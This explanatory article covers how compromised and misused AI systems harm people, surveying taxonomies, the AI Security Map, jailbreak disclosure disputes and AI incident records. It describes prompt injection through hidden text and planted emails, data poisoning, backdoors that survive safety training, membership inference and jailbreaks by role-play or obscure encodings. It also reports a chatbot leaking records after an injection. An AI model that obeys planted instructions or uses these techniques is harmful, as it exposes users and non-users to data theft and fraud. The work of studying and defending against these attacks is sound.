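# Harm from compromised and misused AI systems: how damage reaches people and society

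## What compromise and misuse of an AI system mean

Harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system can begin with an attacker who breaks into it, someone who uses it for a bad purpose, or an unintended error. The resulting damage may look the same. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot with access to customer records. An attacker sends the bank a complaint that contains a line of white text on a white background. The chatbot treats the hidden line as an instruction and emails several thousand records to the attacker. Now suppose a fraudster never touches the bank's systems. He asks an ordinary commercial chatbot to write polite messages in the style of a bank's security department and sends them to the same customers, who reply with the same details.

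Either way, a criminal holds the records. The bank could have prevented the leak, for instance by not letting its chatbot send mail. It could have done very little about the fraud, because nothing at the bank had gone wrong. The fraudster's chatbot had written good letters, as its developer built it to do.

The leak is a compromise, which means that someone without authority alters, takes over, disables or extracts secrets from an AI system or a component it depends on. The fraud is misuse, which means that someone causes harm the developer did not intend by using an AI system that works as built. If the bank's chatbot had confused two customers and sent one the other's statement, that would be a failure, in which a system causes harm through error or unwanted behaviour, with no attacker or malicious user. Most cases can be classified by asking whether the system still worked as built and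 who, if anyone, meant harm.

Working "as built" has to include keeping secrets, because a thief who copies a model leaves it answering exactly as before. Intent is harder to establish, since the same request can come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to stop criminals. Anthropic makes this point in a 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, ask for much the same help as intruders do. They differ from intruders in having authorisation, which a model cannot easily check. Intent also comes in degrees. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a spectrum from unforeseeable accidents through negligence and recklessness to deliberate harm.

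### Where the distinctions come from

Writers on AI risk have not always distinguished compromise from misuse. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveys expected threats under a single heading, malicious use, and both of the bank stories would fall under it. The paper defines the term "loosely", to include all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and considers scenarios in which someone either deploys AI or compromises an AI system to that end. Because the definition depends on intention, the paper excludes algorithmic bias and indirect effects such as mass unemployment.

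By 2019, AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both terms describe only the last step in a chain of causes, in which a person misuses the technology or a system behaves in an unintended way. They cited the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash can fairly be called an accident, but using that term may lead investigators to focus on the software when the cause lay largely in the company.

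Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. It covers cases that the two questions above leave out, in which a system works as built and nobody means harm, but the system still does damage. Railway timetables may have hurried Europe into war in 1914 in a similar way, though historians still argue about this. Better security or stricter account rules would not prevent such harm, because it involves no culprit and no malfunction.

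### What an attacker can attack

A chatbot or other AI product is an assembly of parts, and an attacker can start with any of them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogue many of the methods. The main targets are these:

- Training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious material in the data a model learns from or looks up. Some training sets are little more than lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and change what is on it.
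- The model itself. Someone who can alter a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, can build in a backdoor, a hidden response that a chosen word or phrase sets off. Researchers have found that backdoors can survive later safety training.
- Instructions. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the documents it reads through the same channel, as text. Prompt injection exploits this: the attacker plants text in what the model reads so that it follows the planter's instructions, like the white line in the complaint to the bank.
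- Connected tools. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as running code or browsing in pursuit of a task, can turn a planted sentence into a deed. A malicious email could make a mail assistant send copies of that email to everyone in the user's contact list.
- Software libraries. AI products rest on shared code that other people maintain. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a shared component and so reaches everyone who installs it.
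- Accounts. A thief with a stolen password or access key can use a perfectly intact model at its owner's expense. This is a hybrid case, because the compromise opens the way to misuse.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks. It leaves out failures, meaning inaccuracy and other flaws that do damage without an attacker, so it is not a complete list of what can go wrong with AI.

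Security specialists describe the damage from an attack by the property it destroys. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Hoffmann cites an investigation which found that a particular kind of prompt could make ChatGPT release parts of its training data, including people's phone numbers and home addresses. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct. Experimenters found flaws in Tesla's Autopilot that could make the car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. Availability means that the service keeps working. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on availability in which attackers plant text instructing a model to do a long, pointless task before it answers, or not to use its search tool.

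One attack can break several of these properties in turn. The bank's chatbot lost its integrity when it followed a stranger's instruction, and the customers lost their confidentiality a moment later. The AI Security Map, an attempt to trace such losses from the system to the people they affect, builds on the same three properties. But none of them describes the misuse behind the fraudster's letters. His chatbot disclosed no secrets, behaved correctly and stayed online, so a scheme based only on confidentiality, integrity and availability has trouble accounting for misuse.

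### The parties, and when a weakness becomes a harm

The developer builds the AI model or system, and the deployer puts it into service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users. The attacker may be an outsider or, as with jailbreaks, a user. A non-user is a person harmed by an AI system they do not use. For example, the fraudster's victims never used his chatbot, and many of the bank's customers may never have used the bank's. Society bears losses that no single person can claim for, such as a general reluctance to believe genuine messages from banks.

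Who is harmed depends on the method. Vassilev and colleagues observe that when a third party plants instructions in a web page or an email, the victim is often the model's own user. In misuse, the user causes the harm, usually to someone else.

Vulnerability, incident and harm mean different things. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit. The CVE programme, which catalogues publicly known software flaws, uses much the same definition, according to the blog post *What is a Security Bug?* (2026). An incident is an event in which someone exploits the weakness or the system goes wrong on its own. A harm is the damage that a person or institution then suffers. The ChatGPT and Tesla findings were vulnerabilities, and Hoffmann counts both among experiments that led to no real-world harm. In the fraud, customers lose money although nobody exploited a software flaw. Hoffmann uses the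 term "chain of harm" for the series of events that links an AI system's behaviour to the damage someone suffers. Damage that happens near an AI system without that link does not count as AI harm.

### The dispute over jailbreaks

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to act against its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account rules meant to stop it from helping with harm. Users have asked models to play characters without scruples, or have written forbidden requests in Morse code or a less common language, which the model understands but its safety training may not have covered.

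The answers to the two questions conflict here. The system did not work as built, because it complied with a request its developer built it to refuse. But the person who meant harm was an ordinary user with a valid account, who took nothing from other accounts and did not change the model for other users.

Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks. In addition to breaking availability, integrity and privacy (roughly their word for confidentiality), they list "misuse enablement" as an attacker's goal, which covers deliberate efforts to get round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. They apply this category regardless of what the user wants the output for, since the same techniques serve many purposes. Hoffmann also puts jailbreaks under attacks, one of six mechanisms in the CSET study, while noting that people often attack AI systems in order to misuse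 them. As a result, criminals who made malware with ChatGPT appear under misuse, while hackers who coaxed malware out of GPT-4 and Claude appear under attacks, although the only visible difference is that the second account mentions the coaxing. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, avoid the question of purpose by sorting attacks by technique, and they group jailbreaks with prompt injection. They complain that NIST's arrangement by goal makes identical attacks appear under different names.

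Several companies, by contrast, tend not to treat jailbreaks as security flaws. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company's rewards for reported flaws did not extend to jailbreaks. One reason is that a jailbreak typically affects the user's own session, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) studied AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws and took their title from a quotation expressing a similar view, *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*. Google's observation is correct, but it concerns harm to users, and jailbreaks mostly endanger people who are not users.

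It seems best to classify a case separately from the method of attack, because the same method can be used in both misuse and compromise. Jailbreaking, for example, is a way of attacking safeguards. If a user jailbreaks a system to get help with a crime, the resulting harm is misuse because it comes from what the user does with the output. The case is a compromise if an outsider plants the same words in a document to take over someone else's assistant.

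The choice of label affects who will accept a report. Software companies have long had channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and since 1988 a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has passed such reports to every affected vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly exclude jailbreaks from these channels. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had yielded step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers may also lose legal protection, since probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, and the promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers may not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some reports. Anthropic's *Model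 Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, which work reliably whatever the request, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that participants must sign sweeping confidentiality agreements. Both have a stake in the matter, as Barton-Cooper hunts for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, though their account of which companies exclude jailbreaks does not depend on it.

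Governments may also act on the label "jailbreak", even when the developer disputes it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig traced the government's concern to a possible jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the concern was, and in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after paying customers had been without it for two and a half weeks (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After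 U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026).

After that episode, Anthropic and several partners drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, modelled on the one security teams use for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The security newsletter Resilient Cyber had argued for the same comparison in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, calling jailbreaks "the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation".

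The scale borrows its form from computer security, but it measures how much a misuser gains, as Anthropic's worked example shows. In the example, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output scores zero.

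## The AI Security Map: tracing damage from a system to people

Severity scales for jailbreaks don't cover who gets hurt afterwards, or in what order. Security researchers studied this for ordinary cyberattacks some years ago, and their work is a good place to start because they followed real cases.

### Fifty-seven harms from cyberattacks

Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues (2018), in *A taxonomy of cyber-harms*, set out to list the kinds of damage that a cyberattack can do to an organisation and the people connected with it. They drew on news reports, research into white-collar crime and two public databases of incidents, one of which held more than 5,000 cases. One researcher sorted the material into themes, and a second repeated the sorting independently as a check. They ended up with 57 harms in five categories:

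- Physical or digital harm (15 entries), from corrupted files and stolen data to injury and death.
- Economic harm (16), such as lost sales, fines, ransom payments and job cuts.
- Psychological harm (12), including anxiety, shame and guilt.
- Reputational harm (10), for instance bad publicity or trouble recruiting staff.
- Social and societal harm (4), such as disruption to daily life. A cyberattack on a Ukrainian power company blacked out 700,000 homes.

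Jason Nurse, one of the authors, called 57 a "base figure" in the University of Kent's *At least 57 negative impacts from cyber-attacks*. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, since "frustration" and "feeling upset" are separate entries and the authors concede that economic harm may overlap with the other categories. Their explanation of how one harm leads to another is more useful than the total.

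In July 2015 hackers leaked the details of 33 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs. The first harm was digital, as private records became public and easy to search. The company's reputation suffered next, because it had built its business on discretion and the leak revealed that it had kept data customers had asked it to delete. Lawsuits followed. Criminals used the leaked records to blackmail customers, threatening to tell their partners unless they paid $225 in bitcoin. Many of the email addresses belonged to the US military, which treats adultery as a crime, and 1,200 came from Saudi Arabia, where it can carry the death penalty. Toronto police reported two suicides with a possible link to the leak. Agrafiotis and colleagues list "loss of life" in their chain as a result of the attack, a firmer claim than the police made.

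The blackmailers may have had no part in the original attack. Once the records were public, the company could do little about the later harms. It had a better chance to limit them earlier, when customers asked it to delete their data.

The harms came in a similar order in the other leaks studied, two at Sony and one at the bank JPMorgan. A leak damages the organisation's reputation and then costs it money. The people in the records feel worry or shame, and some later suffer extortion or identity theft. How many of these harms follow depends largely on how quickly and well the people responsible react. The harms can continue for years if the records contain names and social security numbers, which people keep for life.

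Companies tend to overlook damage that falls on others. In 2005 an executive at Sony Pictures reportedly said, "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." Six years later a breach of Sony's PlayStation Network cost the group roughly $171 million, an estimate that excludes customers' losses from identity theft and stolen cards.

The authors chose these cases because detailed accounts existed and the effects lasted, so they are not a fair sample, and a typical chain is probably shorter. The taxonomy also covers technology only as the target of an attack or the channel for one. It could include the bank customers' losses to the fraudster as harm from phishing, but it has no category for the chatbot that wrote his letters.

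### How the map is built

In *AI Security Map* (August 2025), Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues tried to connect attacks on AI, and misuse of it, with the people harmed. They work at KDDI Research, part of the Japanese telecoms group KDDI. They do not cite the 2018 taxonomy. The map is a set of five tables. Each row describes a negative impact, its causes, some defences and, in most cases, the other entries it connects to.

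Two of the tables make up the "information system aspect", which covers nine properties that an AI system should have. Confidentiality, integrity and availability account for 13 impacts, such as a leak of training data or a service that stops responding. The other six have one impact each: explainability, output fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability (whether administrators can keep the system in check) and trustworthiness (whether people can rely on its output).

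The other three tables form the external influence aspect. It covers 20 things that matter to people and society, among them privacy, medical care and the economy, and it sorts 36 impacts by who suffers:

| Who suffers | Impacts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 12 | False information; biased output that costs someone a job; injury |
| Non-users | 13 | Leaked personal data; phishing; imitation of copyrighted work |
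| Society | 9 | Disinformation; damage to medical care or critical infrastructure |
| Providers | 2 | Lost reputation; lost money |

The total is slightly inflated because five of the 36 repeat a label from another group. For example, "Using AI for cyber attacks" appears under both non-users and society.

The map's main purpose is to link its two halves, so that a reader can start from an attack and look up who might suffer, or start from an injury and look up which property of the system may have failed. The tables for non-users and society also have an "abuse" column, which lists the properties an offender exploits while they are intact. This column covers cases like the fraudster's, in which the chatbot lost none of its security properties. His letters belong in a row on AI-written emails that get people to hand over confidential information. The abuse column in that row lists accuracy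 and availability, and his fraud worked because the chatbot wrote well and was available when he wanted it.

The programme that funded the work had started with a simpler division. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's leaflet *人工知能（AI）が浸透するデータ駆動型の経済社会に必要なAIセキュリティ技術の確立* invited research on two kinds of damage: attacks that impair AI systems, which it called the information system aspect, and misuse that harms people, which it called the external aspect. Under that division, attacks affect only the system. In Kato and colleagues' map, both attacks and misuse can harm people, which is surely right, since an attack that makes a bank's chatbot leak information can harm the bank's customers.

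### Direct and indirect chains

Damage can reach people through a direct chain, where the damaged system harms them immediately, or an indirect chain, where one harm causes another before the damage reaches its final victims.

The simplest direct chain in the paper runs from confidentiality to privacy. Membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data, can start this chain. In the usual method, as Kiribuchi and colleagues explain it, the attacker trains imitations of the target model on his own data, so he knows which records each imitation was trained on. A model behaves slightly differently on records from its training data, and the attacker trains a separate model to detect the difference. He then applies this separate model to the target model's answers.

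Suppose a bank trained its system on the records of people who had defaulted on loans. An attacker who finds that a person's record was in the training data then knows that the person defaulted. This violates the person's privacy without any further step, even if they never used the system. The bank could have made the attack harder, for instance by having the system report only its top answer, without its confidence.

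An attack on availability can also reach people directly, at least in theory. An attacker sends a model requests that use up its computing capacity, and the service slows down or stops. The map links this event to seven external elements, including medical care, critical infrastructure and physical harm. For example, if a hospital uses the model to decide which patients a doctor should see first and it stops at a busy hour, patients wait longer and some may get worse. The harm depends on whether the hospital has another way to sort its patients, which the map leaves out. If nurses can take over, the attack does little more than take up staff time. The map lists two defences, access controls and a limit on how much text the model will process. Both are for whoever runs the AI, but the hospital's fallback may matter more.

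Kato and colleagues describe an indirect chain that begins with prompt injection against a language model. The model loses its integrity, and its administrators lose control of its output. The attacker then uses the model to write disinformation. If the disinformation spreads, it distorts people's decisions, including those of people who have never used the model. Kato and colleagues classify this as damage to the "human-centric principle", their term for using AI for the benefit of humans.

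Such a chain can break at several points. The attacker needs a way to spread the text, and readers have to believe it. A social media platform can protect readers by removing the posts, or a newspaper by correcting them, even while the attacker still controls the model.

The attacker could also have asked an ordinary chatbot to write the same text, without prompt injection. The map covers both routes, listing disinformation under lost controllability and under exploited accuracy and availability. Once the text exists, it affects readers the same way in both cases.

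In the paper's main example of a misuse chain, a criminal asks a language model to write malware. This exploits the model's accuracy, because the code has to run, and its availability, because the service has to respond. The criminal then attacks other people's computers, the owners lose money, and enough such attacks harm the economy. For cyberattacks on non-users, the map also lists explainability as an exploited property, presumably because criminals can learn more from a model that explains its code well.

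The system has lost none of its properties, so restoring one cannot protect these victims. A more accurate and reliable model would also help the criminal. The authors therefore recommend defences that are not specific to AI, such as zero-trust security, in which a network checks every request, including those from inside it.

### When misuse turns into harm

Kato and colleagues also argue that misuse does not necessarily hurt anyone when it takes place, and that people suffer once the offender achieves his aim. Malware on a criminal's own laptop, for example, has not yet harmed anyone. This delay gives people other than the developer a chance to act. An email filter can catch the malware, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment.

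This is often true of the largest losses, but some harm occurs earlier. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which Agrafiotis and colleagues also describe, employees received emails threatening their families unless they denounced the company. The employees had reason to be afraid as soon as they read the emails, whether or not they complied.

In other cases the harm is immediate. One row of the map concerns people who use AI to infer someone's character from their facial expressions. The offender wants the inference itself, so the invasion of privacy is complete when the system produces it. The claim is worded cautiously ("not necessarily", "tends to") and is best read as a description of what commonly happens in crimes such as fraud and hacking.

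### Weaknesses in the counts and links

The AI Security Map lists five impacts for confidentiality and four each for integrity and availability, and concludes that attackers tend to make confidentiality their primary target. Two of the five, "training data leakage" and "reconstruction of training data", could reasonably be merged, since both end with an outsider learning what was in the training data. Merging them would remove the lead. The table also counts kinds of damage that researchers have described, and only counts of real incidents could show what attackers prefer. The paper itself remarks that the result fits the amount of research on privacy.

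The AI Security Map also finds that integrity influences more of the other properties than any other property does. The tables support this better, since all six remaining properties depend on integrity. But the finding is partly built into the definition, which requires both that nobody has tampered with the system and that its outputs are "as expected". On this definition any wrong answer is a loss of integrity, even without an attacker, so an ordinary failure looks like a compromise. The map lists biased training data and hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods, as causes of lost integrity alongside deliberate attacks.

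None of the links has a weight or a probability, as the paper acknowledges. Researchers have built numerical models of loss for some crimes, including extortion, but the map has no equivalent. A leak of the developer's hidden instructions to a chatbot connects to one external element, the provider's reputation, while a backdoor connects to twelve. This doesn't show that backdoors do more harm, because the number of links doesn't measure how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. The paper nevertheless infers likelihood from the number of links when it says that impacts on healthcare and critical infrastructure are "more likely to occur" because so many system properties bear on them. A harm with eight possible causes can still be rare if each cause is rare.

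Some links in the map work in only one direction. Leaked training data leads to copyright, but the causes listed under copyright include integrity and controllability, not confidentiality. The rows on availability lead to physical harm, yet the rows on physical harm omit availability. As a result, a reader can trace the hospital chain backwards from "medical care" but not from the injured patient. The map was compiled by hand from papers and guidelines, and it rests on the stated assumption that the compromise of any system property affects people. It cites studies for many of the attacks and defences, but none for the links between a system and its victims.

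The map covers misuse rather thinly. Only eight of the 36 external rows list a property that an offender exploits, and none of the eight concerns users. The column is blank in at least two more rows that describe misuse, including the one on facial expressions. The defences do not always fit the threat. The map lists much the same techniques against phishing as against leaks, such as differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Differential privacy would not have stopped the fraudster, because his victims gave him their details themselves.

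The map also groups victims too broadly. A "consumer" is anyone who uses AI, and a "non-consumer" is everyone else. A woman who loses money to the fraudster counts as a consumer if she uses a chatbot at work, even though she never used the system that harmed her. It would be better to classify victims by whether they used the system that harmed them. Likewise, "AI system provider" covers both the developer and the deployer, so the map cannot help determine which of them could have stopped the harm. The authors acknowledge that their groups are too broad and call for finer ones.

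They also leave the security of AI agents to future work. This is a serious gap because an agent can take the harmful step itself, as the bank's chatbot did. The closest entry in the map is lost controllability, which covers all unintended behaviour without distinguishing harmful text from harmful actions.

The tables also contain no measure of time. Help Net Security's *AI Security Map*, a trade-press article about the paper, opens by warning that a single prompt injection can leak data, damage trust and attract regulators "in hours". Nothing in the map supports that figure, though it may be correct. By contrast, the 2018 taxonomy uses the speed of the response to help explain how far harm spreads.

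### The map in use

Kato and colleagues suggest that people without security expertise could give a language model a news story and the map's list of impacts, and ask which impacts apply. They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one article about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The model picked out impacts on four system properties (integrity, availability, trustworthiness and accuracy) and on two external elements, cyberattacks and the human-centric principle. Kato and colleagues consider the human-centric principle a valuable result because a reader would not easily have thought of it.

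A single article is weak evidence, and the instructions make the result hard to interpret. The sample prompt tells the model to extract only impacts that the article explicitly states, not ones that are merely possible. If the article did state that people's decisions had suffered, a careful reader could have found this without the map, and if it did not, the model did not follow its instructions. The mention of accuracy is also puzzling, because the only impact the map lists under accuracy is a decrease in it, whereas a criminal who misuses a working model depends on its accuracy. The paper reports no comparison with an expert's reading, or with what GPT-4.1 would have answered without the list.

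Even a successful trial of this kind would test only whether the map's labels are convenient. To test whether its chains are right, researchers would have to take incidents with known outcomes, predict the victims from the first event, and compare their predictions with the actual victims.

The map was already public when the paper came out. On 26 March 2025, KDDI's *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* announced a website that combines the map with news, explanatory articles and a database of research that a language model helps to label. Seira Hidano, an author of the paper, leads the project behind the site. Hidano's annual report for the 2024 fiscal year, *安心安全なAI利活用の為の知識・技術の体系化と知識集約環境構築*, describes the map as one of the site's main components and sets out plans to keep updating the contents and to check their validity through user surveys. Such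 surveys could show whether people find the map clear, but they would be a poor test of whether damage spreads along the chains it shows.

### A guide that stops at the system

The guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues, which appeared two months before the paper on the map, covers much of the same technical ground but does not trace the damage to people. It links eleven types of attack to eleven effects on AI systems. For each attack, it lists what the attacker must be able to do, such as send the model a large number of queries, insert material into its training data or access the computer's physical memory. It also includes a table for working backwards from an effect to the attacks that could have caused it. Prompt injection appears beside six of the eleven effects.

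The guide also describes chains in which one attack helps the attacker carry out the next. For example, an attacker who reconstructs a model by querying it repeatedly can use what they learn to extract training data or to find inputs that fool the original. But these chains cover only attacks on AI systems and don't extend to the harm people suffer. The introduction mentions privacy violations, economic damage and threats to public safety, but none of these is among the eleven effects.

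In April 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) issued a second edition of the document on which the guide is based, *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026), or *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*. It adds 64 papers from four security conferences held in 2025, and now covers 12 attacks and 15 effects. It opens with two examples of harm to people: a leak of training data from a medical diagnosis system violates privacy, and abnormal output from a self-driving car can lead to a fatal accident. After that, it again traces effects only as far as the system. The institute covers threats to society in a separate study, announced in *「AIセーフティに関する具体的な影響の調査報告書」の公開* (2025).

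Four of the effects in the second edition are new, and three of those concern availability: a model abandons its task, fails to forget data that its operator wanted deleted, or refuses a request it should have answered. One more year of conference papers changed the balance between the three security properties, which is a reason to distrust counts of impacts. The numbers in the AI Security Map presumably depend just as much on what researchers happened to be studying.

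There is a good case for stopping where the guide does, because published experiments support its links from attack to effect, while the map's further links to patients, voters and bank customers rest on judgement. The guide is more useful to a developer deciding what to test, but a hospital or regulator that wants to know who might suffer needs something like the map. It should treat each link as a question to investigate, not as a forecast.

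Neither scheme covers ordinary break-ins in much detail. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that normal network security is already in place, and they exclude the theft of a model through unauthorised access unless the attack interferes with how the model learns or answers. The map lists extraction through queries as the only cause of a leaked model, and it lists "cyber attack" as one cause of lost controllability without further detail. Neither scheme has an entry for someone who steals a password and then uses a working model as its owner would.

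## What recorded incidents show about the causes of harm

The links between systems and victims in the AI Security Map are based on judgement. Records of real incidents offer a check on them because they describe who was harmed and what went wrong. Researchers often use the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has collected reports of harm and near misses involving AI since November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors review the reports and number each new incident. In mid-November 2026 the latest number was 1828.

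### Six mechanisms

Hoffmann's study for CSET draws on this database. Hoffmann began with more than 200 incidents that CSET had already classified, and looked for patterns in how the chains of harm unfolded. CSET had not chosen those incidents at random, and the database had since grown by more than half. Hoffmann therefore sorted a fresh random sample of 200 to check that the patterns still held. There are six of them, which Hoffmann calls mechanisms. In the first three, somebody means harm:

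- Harm by design. The developer builds the system to do damage. The shopping sites Naver, Coupang and Amazon India face accusations of rigging their search rankings to favour their own products over those of other sellers.
- AI misuse. Only the user means harm. TikTok's moderation software could remove a post once enough users had flagged it, whether or not it broke a rule. Right-wing trolls exploited this by flagging posts from creators who belonged to minorities.
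- Attacks on AI systems. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users jailbroke it to get violent text and instructions for committing crimes.
- AI failures. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and got the hours wrong for more than 19% of recipients. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.
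- Failures of human oversight. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests on behalf of immigrants to the UK. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and they still threw out more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations.
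- Integration harm. The system works and nobody means harm, but it fits badly into its surroundings. A gunshot detector in Chicago sent police out about 70 times a day. Officers then reached emergency callers later and were less likely to make an arrest.

In harm by design, the developer intended the damage, so it does not count as compromise, misuse or failure. Integration harm resembles the structural harm that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

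AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 randomly sampled incidents (45%), far more than any other mechanism. The margin of sampling error is about seven percentage points.

For 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused a system or built it to do harm. An outsider who sees a fake nude photograph usually can't tell whether it came from an app made for the purpose or from a general image generator that a user misused. The difference affects who could have prevented the harm, because a government can ban the app, but only the generator's developer can add safeguards to the generator.

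Outsiders rarely see how a company made its decisions, so some cases might be either harm by design or integration harm. Hoffmann treated these as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. That rule is fair, but it shifts the totals somewhat towards unintentional harm, and her conclusion that most incidents are unintentional depends partly on it.

Few of the recorded attacks had victims. Most were experiments, such as one in which security researchers found ways to alter the answers of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, or make it leak a developer's data. The attacks that caused harm usually involved people jailbreaking a chatbot. These cases are mostly misuse, so there is very little recorded harm from compromise.

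One reason may be that the relevant incidents in the database all involve attacks on systems already in service, so Hoffmann covers only those. Tampering with training data or a shared software library would appear in the database only if someone traced the damage back to it and made the finding public.

### Who generative AI harms

The database also includes incidents with older kinds of AI, among them dozens involving driver-assistance systems and at least eleven wrongful arrests that followed false face-recognition matches. The proportions change when researchers look only at generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video.

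For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues selected 499 such incidents by hand from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. For each incident, they recorded who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and then settled their disagreements.

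| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | Indiscriminate collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

An incident can appear in more than one row. Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents. Weakness against adversarial prompting, the category closest to jailbreaks and prompt injection, contributed to 19 incidents (4%). The AI Security Map has nearly the opposite emphasis.

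Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. The most common group of harms, with 178 cases, consisted mainly of impersonation and the loss of people's rights over their work or likeness. In all but one of those cases, the victim was not a user. Some magazines closed their online submission pages because so many people had sent them AI-written stories. When users were harmed, the most common failure was hallucination.

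Testing how often a model makes things up mainly protects the model's users. It does little for a woman whose face a stranger puts into a pornographic video, and a better model may make the video more convincing. Li and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study how people use these systems as well as what the models can do.

Some incidents caused harm only because two things went wrong. In several, a chatbot invented legal precedents and a lawyer cited them in court without checking. The lawyer could have prevented the harm by spending an afternoon looking up the cases.

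The figures on harm may include harms that never happened, because Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine when a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong. They also warn that their data show which failures and harms occur together but do not establish that one caused the other.

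The finding about non-users may also be specific to generative AI. Velázquez and colleagues (2024), discussed by Li and colleagues, used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that the great majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system.

An earlier count found even fewer compromises. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024. They counted attacks on AI systems as misuse and left out accidents. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people exploited the systems' existing capabilities, usually without much technical skill. The most common aim was to sway public opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%). In one fraud, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be colleagues.

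Almost all the attacks on AI systems in that collection were research or tests, including all eleven cases of prompt injection. Marchal and colleagues found only two real-world compromises. One involved Nightshade, a tool that lets artists invisibly alter their pictures so that models trained on them without permission malfunction. The other was FreedomGPT, a chatbot that gives uncensored answers. Neither much resembles a criminal break-in, and it is doubtful that FreedomGPT counts as a compromise if its makers only adapted a model that anyone may download.

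These results cover a period before companies gave many AI agents access to email, money and code. Marchal and colleagues thought the true number of compromises might be higher, because attackers seldom publicise a jailbreak.

### Three questions about cause

The causal taxonomy in the AI Risk Repository, a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), replaces a list of mechanisms with three questions. As Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, define them, they are:

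- Entity: did a decision or action by a human cause the risk, or one by an AI system?
- Intent: was the outcome expected or unexpected, given the goal that someone or something was pursuing?
- Timing: did the risk occur before or after deployment?

Each question also allows the answer "other", for cases that are unclear.

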